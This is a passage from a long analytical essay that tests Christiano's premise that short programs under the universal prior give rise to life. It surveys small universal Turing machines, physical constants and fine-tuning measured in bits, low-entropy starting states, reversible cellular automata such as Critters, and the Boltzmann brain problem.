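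Small machines can also do more if the tape doesn't start blank. In 2007 Alex Smith proved that a machine with two states and three symbols is universal if its tape starts with an endless pattern that a simpler process can generate. On a blank tape, no halting machine of that size runs for more than 38 steps. By 2009, the smallest two-symbol machine that Turlough Neary and Damien Woods had proved universal with an ordinary finite input had 15 states. Blanchard and colleagues list as an open question whether a universal five-state machine exists.

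The comparison with Christiano's guess is also imperfect because this debate is usually about machines with several tapes. One tape supplies random input bits, one receives the output, and one or more serve as working memory. A machine with two working tapes reads three symbols at once, counting the input, so each state needs eight instructions instead of two. Suppose each instruction writes to both working tapes, moves along both, advances the input or not, prints a 0, a 1 or nothing, and chooses the next state. A two-state machine then has 16 instructions with 192 options each, and takes 121 bits to specify. A four-state machine takes 275 bits. Christiano's guess is more plausible for machines like these, but they take several times as many bits to specify as the simple ones, which take 14 to 35.

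The random input also helps. If almost any random bits lead to life, they provide a varied starting state without reducing the program's weight. If life needs particular bits, each one halves the program's weight, just as an extra bit in the machine's description would. The Busy Beaver census used blank tapes, so we can't use it to tell which case holds.

### Programs that halt early or never

In *Most programs stop quickly or never halt* (2008), Cristian Calude and Michael Stay proved that a program still running after a long time will almost certainly run forever. If an N-bit program halts at step t, the program describes t in about N bits, since one can run it and count the steps. Hardly any numbers much larger than 2^N have descriptions that short, so a late step chosen at random is very unlikely to be one at which an N-bit program halts. The exact probability depends on how one chooses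 the step, and Calude and Stay assume a computable distribution over running times. Programs that halt very late, such as the Busy Beaver winners, do exist but are rare.

This doesn't undermine Christiano's premise. The theorem doesn't restrict what the programs that run forever do, so they could include a world with life as well as a loop.

Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved a result about machines that run on a tape with a left end and stop if they move off it. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (2006), they showed that as the number of states grows, the share of machines that fall off before repeating a state approaches 100%. A machine with a huge number of states keeps meeting instructions it hasn't used before, so at first its moves are like coin flips, and a random walk that starts at the edge sooner or later steps over it.

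The share of machines that are still on the tape when they first repeat a state falls slowly as the number of states grows. By a rough estimate, it is still about 3% for machines with a million states. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that the result also depends heavily on the model. The argument fails if the tape is endless in both directions, because there is no edge for the head to fall off.

Such crashes can't reduce the share of interesting programs to zero under the universal prior. If an interpreter for some better-behaved kind of machine takes c bits, the programs that begin with it hold 2^−c of the prior's weight, no matter how many other programs crash. The remaining bits specify a law and a starting state for the better-behaved machine, and life has to arise from some of those choices.

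## Physical constants and the cost of a universe like ours

Nobody has found life in an automaton or a small Turing machine, but our universe contains it. If an N-bit program could compute a universe like ours, that program would produce replicators, evolution and civilizations. Nobody has written such a program, so we have only estimates of N.

### What the program would have to contain

The program would need the laws of physics, values for their constants, and a version of both that a computer can run step by step. It would also need a starting state, which would add further to its length.

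Two theories cover the known laws: general relativity for gravity, and the Standard Model for the known particles and the other forces. Baez (2011), in *How Many Fundamental Constants Are There?*, counts 26 constants in them. The speed of light, Planck's constant and Newton's gravitational constant are not on his list, because in suitable units they all equal 1. The 26 are:

- 15 masses, for six quarks, three neutrinos, the electron and its two heavier relatives, and the W, Z and Higgs particles;
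- 2 force strengths, for electromagnetism and the strong force, which holds nuclei together;
- 8 numbers that govern how quarks and neutrinos change from one type to another;
- the cosmological constant, which is the energy density of empty space.

Baez also leaves out numbers that a computer can generate, such as 0 and π. These also take few bits to specify under the universal prior. *Dimensionless constants, cosmology and other dark matters* (Tegmark, Aguirre and colleagues, 2005) also lists 26 constants for particle physics, but not the same 26. It includes an angle called θ, which Baez omits because experiments can't distinguish it from zero, and it puts the cosmological constant among five additional numbers for cosmology. That makes 31, and the paper lists six more that better measurements might require.

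Life doesn't depend on all of these. *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe* (Adams, 2019) reduces the particle physics to seven numbers: the masses of the electron, up quark and down quark, and the strengths of the four forces. The top quark's mass hardly matters, so a program could use any convenient value that lets the quark decay. Life also doesn't need the constants to be as precise as our measurements of them. *Fine-tunings in nucleosynthesis and the emergence of life* (Meißner, Metsch and Meyer, 2025) reports that nuclear reactions in stars and the Big Bang only require θ to be below about 0.1, whereas the experimental limit is about 10⁻¹¹. A program can set θ to 0, which satisfies both limits.

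The equations assume continuous space and time, so a program would have to approximate them, perhaps on a fine grid. Physicists already calculate the strong force this way, but the whole Standard Model is harder. *Seeking inspiration from the Standard Model in order to go beyond it* (Nielsen, Surlykke and Rugh, early 1990s) lists as a possible paradox that the model's particles, whose left-handed and right-handed forms behave differently, are hard to approximate this way. A program for life has an easier task than a physicist's simulation, because it only has to preserve whatever stars and chemistry depend on, and its running time doesn't matter.

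### Estimates of the total

Nielsen and colleagues also counted the bits in the Standard Model, to measure how much remains for physics to explain. They assign about 10 bits to a constant measured to one part in 1,000, plus a few more if it is surprisingly large or small. The constants total 143 to 155 bits. The choice of particles, forces and dimensions adds 21 to 115 bits, depending on whether four assumptions about the particles are accepted as explaining most of that choice. Gravity adds about 10 bits, for a total of 174 to 280.

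This total leaves out quantum field theory, the framework in which physicists state the model. They wrote that explaining it from scratch would take "a huge amount of information". But the count for the constants is higher than life requires. The masses of the electron and its two relatives alone account for more than 50 bits, mostly because experiments have measured them so precisely.

Other estimates are rougher. One contributor to the LessWrong debate put our universe at perhaps "a few hundred bits" but gave no calculation. In the forum thread *Estimating the Kolmogorov complexity of the known laws of physics*, a commenter tried to trace a figure of 500 bits to string theory, a candidate deeper theory whose many solutions correspond to different particles and constants. The commenter allowed 500 bits for picking out our solution and probably a few hundred more for the theory itself. But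 Adams gives 10⁵⁰⁰ as a typical estimate of the number of solutions, and picking out one of them would take 1,661 bits. Fewer bits could be enough if many of the solutions allow life.

At the other extreme, another LessWrong contributor found that existing programs for solving basic equations of physics, such as Schrödinger's, take up about a megabyte, or 8 million bits. Programmers don't write such software to be short, so the figure is a very loose upper limit, and it covers only part of physics. The length of the equations is no better as a guide because, as Richard Feynman pointed out, all the laws of physics fit into "A = 0" if A stands for enough hidden detail.

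These estimates don't establish a total, but around 1,000 bits is a reasonable guess, which would give the program a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. If the framework took 10,000 bits, a universe like ours would lie outside Xu's range, which ends at 8,000 bits.

### From a range to a number of bits

Fine-tuning is the claim that some constants must lie within narrow ranges for life to exist. Suppose a constant can have any value from 0 to 1, and life needs it to fall in a window of width w. A program can give the value as a binary fraction with n digits. Such fractions are 2⁻ⁿ apart, so at least one falls inside the window once 2⁻ⁿ is smaller than w. About log₂(1/w) bits are therefore enough, plus a few to mark where the digits end.

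For a window from 0.30 to 0.35, the width w is 0.05 and log₂(20) is about 4.3, so five binary digits are certain to be enough. Four are enough here, because 5/16 is 0.3125. The formula gives an upper limit, and the number of digits needed can be far smaller if a tiny window contains a number with few binary digits.

### The cosmological constant

A positive cosmological constant speeds up the expansion of the universe, and if it is too large, matter never gathers into galaxies. A large negative one makes the universe collapse. *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Life* (Barnes, 2021) gives the observed value as about 1.2 × 10⁻¹²³ in Planck units, which set the speed of light, Planck's constant and Newton's constant to 1.

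*Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing* (2017) gives generous limits for the cosmological constant. Above 10⁻¹¹⁰ no structure forms, and below −10⁻⁹⁰ the universe collapses after one second. If the constant could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, specifying a value in that window would take about 300 bits. But life needs far longer than a second, and *Testing the Multiverse* (Barnes, 2017) puts the range that allows galaxies and other bound structures at no more than one part in 10¹¹⁰, which would take at least 365 bits. A window of one part in 10¹²⁰ would take 399 bits.

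These figures assume that the program writes out every digit, including more than a hundred zeros after the decimal point, but it could use a formula instead. The number 2⁻⁴⁰⁸ is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹²³, close to the observed value, and the exponent 408 takes only 9 bits, plus a few for the instruction to raise 2 to that power. Nielsen and colleagues reasoned similarly and counted the smallness of the constant as about 8 bits.

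Leaving out the cosmological constant shortens the program further, and Adams finds that a universe without it could be habitable. In *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024) modelled values from zero to 100,000 times the observed one. The share of ordinary matter that ever turns into stars peaks at about 27%, for values between 0.01 and 1 times the observed one. For larger values, the share drops below 5% only when the constant is more than 100 times its observed value.

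A value with a short description might not work, though, if the program has to reproduce quantum field theory. In that theory every kind of particle contributes to the energy of empty space, and Barnes calculates that even the well-understood contributions exceed the observed total by 55 powers of ten. The contributions would have to cancel almost exactly, to as many as 123 decimal places if the theory holds up to the Planck scale. Writing out a constant that cancelled them would take about 400 bits, because its digits would look random. The program could instead calculate the energy of empty space from the rest of the law and subtract it. In principle that takes only some extra instructions and a great deal of running time, but nobody can say how many instructions without a theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics.

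### A quark mass and the strong force

Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks, whose masses affect which nuclei are stable. The down quark has a mass of 4.8 MeV (million electronvolts), and Adams finds that the largest value compatible with life is about 7 times the smallest. If every mass up to the Planck mass, about 10²² MeV, were equally likely, specifying a mass in that range would take about 70 bits. On a logarithmic scale, where each power of ten counts equally, the range covers 0.85 powers of ten out of about 22, so specifying it takes only 5 bits. The six known quark masses are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

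The range is much narrower if life needs stars to make carbon and oxygen in the usual way. Stars make carbon by fusing three helium nuclei, and the reaction is fast enough only because carbon has an energy level, the Hoyle state, just above the combined energy of those nuclei. Meißner and colleagues estimate that the limit on how far the up and down quark masses can change together before carbon or oxygen becomes scarce is between 0.4% and 5%. Specifying the masses that precisely takes 9 to 13 bits on the same logarithmic scale.

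They also report a limit of less than a tenth of a percent, based on the deuterium left over from the Big Bang. *Fine-tunings in radiative α-particle capture on 12C at astrophysical energies* (2026) likewise describes the Big Bang limits on quark masses as tighter than those from carbon production. But the Big Bang limits come from comparing calculations with the amounts astronomers observe, and a universe with a different amount of deuterium could still contain life.

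The strong force is more contentious. Barnes argues that if it were a few percent weaker, the deuteron (one proton bound to one neutron) would fall apart. Stars like the Sun form deuterons in the first step of burning hydrogen. Without deuterons, burning hydrogen would require three particles to collide at once, at temperatures and densities too extreme for a stable star to form.

Adams disagrees and describes several ways stars could work without deuterons. Small stars could shine by slowly contracting, and large ones could make heavy elements when they explode. Others could burn hydrogen through three-particle reactions, or through a cycle that uses a trace of carbon as a catalyst. A somewhat stronger force would let two protons bind, which some earlier writers expected would make stars burn out catastrophically. Adams reports that the stars' central temperature would drop from 15 million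 degrees to about 1 million, but that they would otherwise work normally.

Adams therefore allows the strength of the force to vary over three powers of ten. Requiring bound deuterons and unbound proton pairs would reduce the range to about 0.06 of a power of ten, and requiring the usual carbon reaction would reduce it to 0.01. On a logarithmic scale, the first requirement would add about 6 bits and the second about 8. Adams considers the carbon requirement unnecessary too, because stars could make carbon in two separate steps in a universe where beryllium-8 was stable. This nucleus, made of two helium nuclei, misses being stable by a small amount of energy.

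### Narrow ranges or wide ones

*The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life*, a 2011 review, concludes that only a very small subset of possible laws, constants and initial conditions allows intelligent life. Barnes compares the constants to a tightrope walker. Adams, by contrast, thinks a universe needs far less precise tuning than a radio does.

The two sides disagree about some of the astrophysics, as with the deuteron, but they also measure ranges differently. Barnes compares the allowed range of the cosmological constant with everything up to the Planck scale, while Adams compares the largest allowed value with the observed one. Adams finds that the constant could be 10¹⁰ times larger if the early universe had been lumpier, and another 10¹² times larger if there were also more ordinary matter per photon. Even then it would be tiny in Planck units, so the allowed range can be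 wide by Adams's measure and narrow by Barnes's.

*Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?* (2021) calls the degree of tuning unsettled. Determining it would require the limits of the ranges and a probability distribution over the possible values, and Adams notes that physics doesn't yet supply the distribution. The universal prior supplies one, though it depends on the choice of machine. Like a logarithmic scale, it gives very small numbers relatively high probability if they have simple descriptions.

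The table converts Adams's ranges into bits. The conversion allows each constant to lie anywhere within 40 powers of ten on a logarithmic scale, a range wide enough to include the strength of gravity, 6 × 10⁻³⁹.

| Quantity | Allowed range (powers of ten) | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Up quark mass | over 3 | 3.7 |
| Down quark mass | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| Electron mass relative to the proton | 5 | 3.0 |
| Gravity | over 10 | 2.0 |
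| Weak force | at least 6 | 2.7 |
| Electromagnetism | 4 | 3.3 |
| Strong force | 3 | 3.7 |
| Lumpiness of the early universe | 4 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary matter per photon | 6 | 2.7 |
| Dark matter per photon | 6 | 2.7 |
| Energy scale of empty space | at least 10 | 2.0 |

The total is about 35 bits, which is probably too low, because changing one constant shifts the limits on others, and some combinations within these ranges would not allow life. If life instead required all eleven numbers to be within 1% of particular values, each would take about 12 bits and the total would be about 134. The difference of about 99 bits corresponds to a factor of about 10³⁰ in weight, but it is smaller than the uncertainty about the length of the laws themselves.

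### A program that tries every constant

A program could also omit the constants and run the law with every combination of values. Suppose the law takes 500 bits, suitable constants take 100, and the read-out rule takes 20 (these figures are also invented). A program that states the constants is then 620 bits long. One that loops over them might need 30 bits for the loop instead of those 100, which makes it 550 bits long, and one of the universes it computes contains life.

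But if the read-out rule is to sample a universe with life, it must specify which one, which takes about 100 bits. The looping program is then 650 bits long, 30 more than the direct one. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth quotes Wei Dai, who divides a world's description into laws, starting conditions and a pointer that picks out a place within the world. The looping program specifies the constants in the pointer rather than in the laws. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* similarly notes that the Earth could be far more complex than a whole multiverse that contains it, because of the bits needed to locate it.

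The pointer can occasionally be shorter than the constants it replaces. For example, a rule might read from the first universe in which a certain 60-bit pattern appears, which would save 40 bits minus the length of the search instructions. But this would help only if the pattern singled out universes with life, and a lifeless universe full of random activity would eventually produce any 60-bit pattern by chance.

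The loop therefore supports the existence reading of the premise, because it lets a shorter program contain life, but it does little for the mass reading if only programs whose output depends on the inhabitants count. Some cosmologists propose that nature works like the loop, with different constants in different regions of a much larger space. The constants we measure would then help specify our location in that space rather than belong to the fundamental law.

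### Whether other simple laws would be barren

If most small changes to our laws rule out life, most simple universes might be lifeless too. *Is the Multiverse Hypothesis capable of explaining the Fine Tuning of Nature Laws and Constants?* (2011) describes hospitable combinations of laws and constants as "(at least apparently) scarce". Tegmark and colleagues use "fecundity" for the opposite view, that some form of intelligent life will emerge under extremely varied circumstances. The typicality reading of Christiano's premise needs something close to fecundity.

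Fine-tuning arguments are limited because physicists mostly keep our equations and change the numbers in them, which explores only laws similar to ours. *Fundamental constants* (2024) stresses how difficult it is to go beyond small, local changes, and mentions a possibly habitable universe with no weak force. Adams describes how such a universe could work if it had less ordinary matter per photon than ours. The Big Bang would leave enough hydrogen, and stars could burn deuterium for about a billion years. Removing a force is a much bigger change than altering a quark mass by 5%, but it might do less harm.

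In cellular automata, someone who studied only the rules closest to Life would be far too optimistic about the rest. Life has no adjustable constants, but one can flip the 18 entries of its rule one at a time. Flipping any of the four entries for births with zero to three live neighbours takes Life out of the promising group in Eppstein's survey, and flipping any of the other 14 leaves it in. So 78% of the rules one flip away from Life are in the promising group, compared with 6% of all Life-like rules.

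In physics the error could be in the opposite direction. Laws similar to ours could be barren, while hospitable ones are common among laws that differ more from ours. Nobody can check this, because there is no agreed list of alternative laws to count.

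## Starting states, entropy and Boltzmann brains

To determine a history, a program must specify a starting state as well as a law and its constants. Our universe seems to have begun in an extremely unusual state. If describing such a state took very many bits, the fourth link in the premise would fail for worlds like ours, however short their laws were.

### The Past Hypothesis

A microstate of a gas is a complete list of its particles' positions and speeds. Microstates that look alike on a large scale make up a macrostate. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann defined a macrostate's entropy as S = k log W, where W measures how many microstates it contains and k is a constant. In *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, Goldstein considers a gas of 10²⁰ particles in a box. Letting the gas fill the whole box instead of one half doubles the positions available to each particle, which multiplies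 the number of microstates by 2^(10²⁰). Almost every microstate therefore looks like an evenly spread gas, and a gas that starts in one half will almost certainly spread out.

The same reasoning goes wrong when applied to the past. The basic laws work equally well in both directions of time, so most microstates that look like today's world would have come from a state of higher entropy. Assuming that entropy was low at the start of an experiment only moves the problem to an earlier moment. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) explains that this regress ends only if the universe itself began with low entropy. The philosopher David Albert named this postulate the Past Hypothesis in 2000.

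The physicist Roger Penrose estimated how special the universe's starting state was by comparing it with a universe that had collapsed into one black hole. The forum post *Phase-Space volume V* reproduces his calculation. The black hole's entropy is about 10⁴³ per baryon (a proton or neutron), and 10⁸⁰ baryons give a total of 10¹²³. Since entropy is a logarithm, the number of microstates is about 10^(10¹²³). The actual starting macrostate was so much smaller that a microstate chosen at random would have about one chance in 10^(10¹²³) of belonging to it. *A Mechanism for Entanglement?* (2024) quotes Penrose's image of a Creator aiming a pin at a tiny box in the space of all possible states.

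Philosophers disagree about how to treat the universe's low-entropy beginning. According to *Arrow(s) of Time without a Past Hypothesis* (2018), some think it needs an explanation, some think it neither needs nor allows one, and some call it a law of nature. Chen (2017), in *Quantum Mechanics in a Time-Asymmetric Universe*, notes that Richard Feynman had already suggested the last view. The choice between these views doesn't change the length of a universe program, because a bit adds the same length whether it is in the law or in the starting state.

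### A random start and a written one

A probability of one in 10^(10¹²³) corresponds to about 3.3 × 10¹²³ bits, whereas the top of Xu's range for a whole universe is 8,000 bits. If a program had to draw its starting state at random from all possible microstates, the premise would fail for universes like ours.

But a program can write the state instead, just as a short program can print a hundred 1s, which coin flips would almost never produce. An instruction to leave every cell dead takes only a few bits, and it works for a grid of any size. In the early universe, matter and energy were also spread almost evenly. *Statistical Mechanics* explains that in a universe dominated by gravity, a uniform density has very low entropy, because gravity tends to pull matter into clumps. A starting state with a short description can therefore have the low entropy that the Past Hypothesis requires.

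This argument covers only the macrostate. A smooth gas has a vast number of possible microstates, and the program must start from one of them. Boltzmann's reasoning shows that most of them evolve normally, but Goldstein points out that some do not. Hardly any microstates have short descriptions, so one that has a short description is atypical and might be one of the exceptions.

### Two measures of disorder

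Thermodynamic entropy depends on how many microstates look alike, while description length is the number of bits needed to specify one of them. A state can therefore have high entropy and a very short description. For example, suppose an observer of a row of 1,000 cells can see only how many are live in each half. The macrostate with the highest entropy has 250 live cells in each half and includes about 2⁹⁹⁰ arrangements. One of them is the row in which live and dead cells alternate, which a short loop can print.

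Description length can grow only very slowly under a deterministic law. To describe a world's state after t steps, one can join the shortest programs for the starting state, the law and the number t, and add a fixed routine that applies the law t times. Valid programs mark their own ends, so the machine can tell the parts apart. This gives

K(state at t) ≤ K(start) + K(law) + K(t) + c,

where c is the length of the fixed routine. Suppose the start takes 100 bits and the law takes 1,000, the rough guess for our physics. If one step lasts a Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, the universe is about 8 × 10⁶⁰ steps old, and that number takes at most about 220 bits. The whole present state would then take about 1,320 bits plus c, and waiting until the universe was twice as old would add about one bit. *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* (2015) credits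 Wojciech Zurek with deriving this logarithmic growth.

If the law is also reversible, so that each state has exactly one predecessor, description length can't fall much either. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) proved in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* that applying such a law once raises description length by between zero and K(law), up to a constant, if the state and the law share no information. They convert one bit to 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, the physical unit of entropy. The 1,220 bits for the law and the time in the example come to about 10⁻²⁰ joules per kelvin. Melting a gram of ice raises entropy by about 1.2 joules per kelvin, or about 10²³ bits.

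The ice can melt in a deterministic world because thermodynamic entropy leaves out most of the microscopic detail. As a gas spreads, its particles' positions and speeds become related in intricate ways that preserve the information about where the gas came from. A record of only the density in each part of the box omits these relations. The current densities therefore don't determine the later ones exactly, so the process looks random at that scale. Ebtekar and Hutter conclude that large increases in entropy require this apparent randomness, which in classical physics comes from grouping microstates together.

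Neither measure tracks how interesting a world is. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) simulates cream mixing into coffee on a grid. It blurs each picture to remove random detail and estimates how many bits the blurred version takes. Separate layers and a uniform mixture both have short descriptions, but the tendrils that form in between need longer ones. The paper proves that this complexity never becomes large if the particles don't interact. In its simulations, the complexity rose and then fell when they did interact. A low-entropy start therefore leaves time for structure to form before equilibrium, but the law determines whether any forms.

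### Starts that are too simple

A perfectly uniform start creates the opposite difficulty. If every cell has the same state and the same neighbourhood, a deterministic rule that treats all cells alike gives them all the same next state. In Life, every cell in a grid full of live cells has eight live neighbours, so the whole grid dies in one step and stays empty. A grid tiled with copies of one 4×4 block does only slightly better. It stays tiled that way, so it can take at most 65,536 forms and must start repeating within that many steps.

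Our universe was not perfectly smooth. Its early density varied from place to place by about one part in 100,000, and gravity turned those variations into galaxies. A universe program needs some source of irregularity too, and there are several candidates:

| Source | Approximate extra bits | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| One live cell on an empty grid | A few | Activity must spread and continue |
| An arbitrary n×n pattern | n² | Some pattern of that size must lead to life |
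| A pseudo-random formula | Tens to a few hundred | Its hidden regularity must not prevent life |
| Random bits from the input | log₂(1/f), plus instructions to read them | A share f of the random starts must lead to life |

A small seed often takes few bits to specify, but its activity can easily die out. The R-pentomino, a five-cell pattern in Life, fits in a 3×3 square and so takes about 9 bits. It remains active for 1,103 steps before settling into still patterns, oscillators and a few departing gliders. A single live cell dies in Life, but under Rule 30 it produces an irregular pattern that can spread over 2,000,001 cells after a million steps. The rule itself generates this pseudo-randomness, meaning that the pattern looks random but has a short description.

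A separate formula can also fill the starting grid with pseudo-random values before the law is first applied, as xem's program does. These values mustn't contain a pattern that interferes with the world's development, but they don't have to pass every test of randomness. Nobody knows a general way to check whether a formula's values would interfere with the development of life.

Random bits from the input add almost nothing to a program's effective length if life develops from nearly any choice of them, but a program shouldn't always fill the whole world with them. Under many reversible laws, a grid in which every cell is live or dead at random is already close to maximum entropy, so Penrose's tiny odds apply again. A program can provide irregularity while keeping entropy low by using the random bits for small variations on a smooth background, or for one random region in an otherwise empty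 space.

### Reversible and irreversible laws

Flint (2021) asked in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* whether a machine built in Life could take control of a large random region around it and turn it into a chosen picture. Christiano commented that the question changes in our physics, which, unlike Life, is reversible and conserves quantities such as energy and momentum. He wrote that under a reversible law the task must be impossible on average, and that a machine can succeed only if its surroundings are favourable, for instance mostly empty.

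A reversible law never turns two different states of the world into the same one. A patch of 100 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. If a machine can wipe the patch clean whatever its state, each of those states must leave the rest of the world in a different state, so the patch's disorder moves into its surroundings. Living things have the same problem, so they need a supply of low entropy, such as food or sunlight, and somewhere to release the disorder they produce.

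Oscar Cunningham, another commenter, suggested the automaton Critters as a reversible alternative to Life. It divides the grid into 2×2 blocks and shifts the division diagonally by one cell after each step. A block with exactly two live cells stays unchanged. In any other block, every cell flips between live and dead, and a block that had three live cells also rotates 180 degrees. Each of the 16 possible blocks has a different successor, so one can run the rule backwards. Specifying one of the 16! reversible block rules takes about 44 bits, compared with 18 for Life.

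When Christiano asked why people talked so much more about Life than Critters, Cunningham suggested that Critters' more complicated rule makes it a worse example of complexity from simple beginnings. He also suggested that self-replication is harder to demonstrate in Critters, because any replicator "would have to be fed with some food source." Christiano also mentioned second-order automata, in which a cell's next state depends on the previous time step as well as the current one. For example, one can apply Life's rule to the current grid, then flip the result wherever the cell was live one step earlier. Repeating the operation on the later two grids in reverse order recovers the earliest one. This method makes almost any rule reversible, but requires a short extra instruction and a second starting grid.

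Life itself destroys information. A grid with one live cell and a completely empty grid both lead to an empty grid, so you can't tell from the result which came first. A machine in Life can therefore remove disorder without storing it elsewhere. But the same property allows activity to die out for good, and random starts mostly settle into ash. A finite reversible world can't get permanently stuck this way. It has a limited number of states and no two lead to the same successor, so it must eventually return to its starting state.

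Worlds with irreversible laws therefore depend less on starting with low entropy, while worlds with reversible laws are less at risk of permanent extinction. Christiano's premise is compatible with either kind of law. A short program can start a reversible world in a mostly empty or smooth state, which provides the low entropy that Cunningham's replicators would need.

### Boltzmann brains

Boltzmann also considered that the universe might be infinitely old and mostly in equilibrium, and that our part of it might be a rare chance fluctuation. In 1931 the astronomer Arthur Eddington objected that small fluctuations are exponentially more common than large ones, so such a universe should contain no more order than its observers need to exist. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll, 2017) takes this argument to its limit, the Boltzmann brain. This is an observer that forms by chance in surroundings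 as close to equilibrium as possible, with false memories of an earlier life.

Carroll estimates that for a brain of about 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons to form by chance, entropy must fall by about 10⁶⁶ in units of k. The probability of this happening in a given place and second is around e^(−10⁶⁶). If the universe lasted 10¹⁸ seconds, about its present age, there would be practically no Boltzmann brains. If it lasted e^(10¹²²) seconds and kept fluctuating, there would be around e^(10¹²²) of them, against at most 10¹²⁴ ordinary observers. Once a planet and a star exist, evolution is much more likely than chance to produce brains. But starting from equilibrium, a whole biosphere is far less likely to appear by chance than a single brain.

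Carroll argues that a theory which predicts such a universe undermines itself. Suppose a physicist concludes from telescopes and textbooks that Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers. Nearly all observers with exactly the physicist's memories and surroundings would then be chance fluctuations. Their memories of telescopes and textbooks would be no guide to the real universe, so the physicist would have no reason to trust the evidence for the theory. Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable and recommends giving them a prior probability at or near zero. Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that they are unstable but thinks ordinary Bayesian reasoning can rule them out without this extra principle.

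It is also unclear whether our own universe will produce Boltzmann brains. If its expansion keeps accelerating, it will approach an almost empty state with a tiny, constant temperature. Carroll and two colleagues argued that this quantum state doesn't change over time, so nothing in it fluctuates into a brain. Others interpret the state differently.

### Why their number may not matter

Short programs can run for enormous numbers of steps, so the universal prior surely includes worlds with far more Boltzmann brains than evolved agents. But a program whose output depends on one observer must include a pointer to that observer. The weights of all the pointers into a world add up to at most 1, however large the world is, so adding more places leaves less weight for most of them.

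Suppose a world has an early period with 2³⁰⁰ places, one in 2¹⁰⁰ of which holds an evolved agent, and a late period with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ places, one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of which holds a Boltzmann brain. There are then 2²⁰⁰ evolved agents and 2⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ Boltzmann brains. If pointers to the early period have a total weight of 2⁻¹⁰, spread evenly over its places, the evolved agents get 2⁻¹¹⁰ of the weight. Even if pointers to the late period had a total weight of 1, spread the same way, the Boltzmann brains would get only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Within each period, the observers' share of the weight equals the fraction of places they occupy, however many observers there are.

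The difference is far greater with Carroll's figures. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres and has lasted less than 10¹⁸ seconds, so about 328 bits are enough to locate any observer in it to the nearest cubic metre and second. There are fewer than 2^(10⁶⁵) pointers shorter than 10⁶⁵ bits, and each place they point to has a chance of about e^(−10⁶⁶) of containing a Boltzmann brain. If simply described places are no more likely than others to contain one, the expected total number of brains at these places is practically zero.

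Cunningham's comments on Flint's post contain a similar calculation for Life. A particular pattern of n cells should turn up about once in a random field of 2ⁿ cells, so a field of 10¹²⁰ cells should contain patterns of up to about 398 cells, just short of a 20×20 square. A short program can specify a field large enough to contain any finite pattern, including an intelligent one if such patterns exist. But if the program must also locate the pattern, it needs about n bits to pick out the right spot among 2ⁿ. Writing the pattern directly into the starting state takes about as many bits, so relying on chance assembly doesn't make the program shorter.

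### Müller's version and the objections

In *Law without law*, Müller (2018) reaches a related conclusion from a more radical starting point. He treats observers' states, rather than the external world, as basic, and postulates that a version of the universal prior gives the actual chances of what an observer will experience next. In his example, Bob lives on a planet in a universe that also contains 10⁹⁰ Boltzmann brains with exactly his memories. Simple counting suggests odds of 10⁹⁰ to one that Bob will see his surroundings dissolve into chaos.

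Müller compares two ways a program could follow one of the copies. It could scan the universe in a pseudo-random order and report whatever observer it finds. Such a program is short, but it is extremely unlikely to report exactly Bob's memories. It could instead search for those memories, but it would have to contain a full description of them. A program that follows Bob on his planet avoids both problems, because ordinary physical history produces his memories. Bob should therefore expect life to go on as usual, however many copies there are.

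In *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), the philosopher Kelvin McQueen challenges this treatment. An observer's state, as Müller defines it, includes more than conscious experience. In Müller's example, an insect's nervous system may register the edge of a table without the insect being aware of it, which makes the insect's fall predictable. A Boltzmann brain's state might likewise contain traces of the chaos around it, which would make its disintegration predictable too. Müller replies that the vast majority of Boltzmann brains are almost uncorrelated with their surroundings, so even a complete description of the brain would hardly help predict what comes next.

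Müller's conclusion holds, but the odds are much less extreme than the chance of any single noisy string suggests. If the next 100 bits are pure noise, each string has a chance of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but there are about 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Their total probability depends on how likely the noise is to begin at that moment. A program whose output is ordered for exactly n bits needs about K(n) extra bits to specify when the order stops. For a typical n around 10¹⁵, that is at least 50 bits, which makes the chance about one in 10¹⁵ at most.

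McQueen and Müller agree that two questions need more work. One is what Müller's probabilities are probabilities of, since he denies that a self moves from one state to the next. The other is how observers should make predictions when they can access only part of their own state. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) says it is too strong to claim that the approach has eliminated the Boltzmann brain problem for cosmology as a whole.

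Carroll would object to the pointer argument because he thinks observers with identical evidence should count equally. He thinks it is cheating to favour those with accurate memories, because nobody can check from the inside whether their own memories are accurate. Pointer weights favour some identical observers over others only because their locations are easier to describe. The universal prior wasn't designed to produce that result, but this doesn't make it a good guide to what an observer should believe. The objection is weaker against Christiano's premise, which concerns how much weight programs with evolved agents have, not what those agents should believe about themselves.

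A more direct difficulty is that a pointer can be a search instead of a set of coordinates. The program might look for the first pattern that passes a short test for intelligence, which could take far fewer bits than describing a particular brain. Nobody has written such a test, so its length is unknown. In a world like ours, a search that runs forward in time would find evolved observers long before any Boltzmann brains. In a world that is always in equilibrium, it would find a chance observer instead. An isolated brain would usually fall apart soon after being found, but a stricter test could require a civilization that lasts a million years. Carroll notes that such a civilization would also eventually appear by chance.

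## Self-replicating machines built in cellular automata

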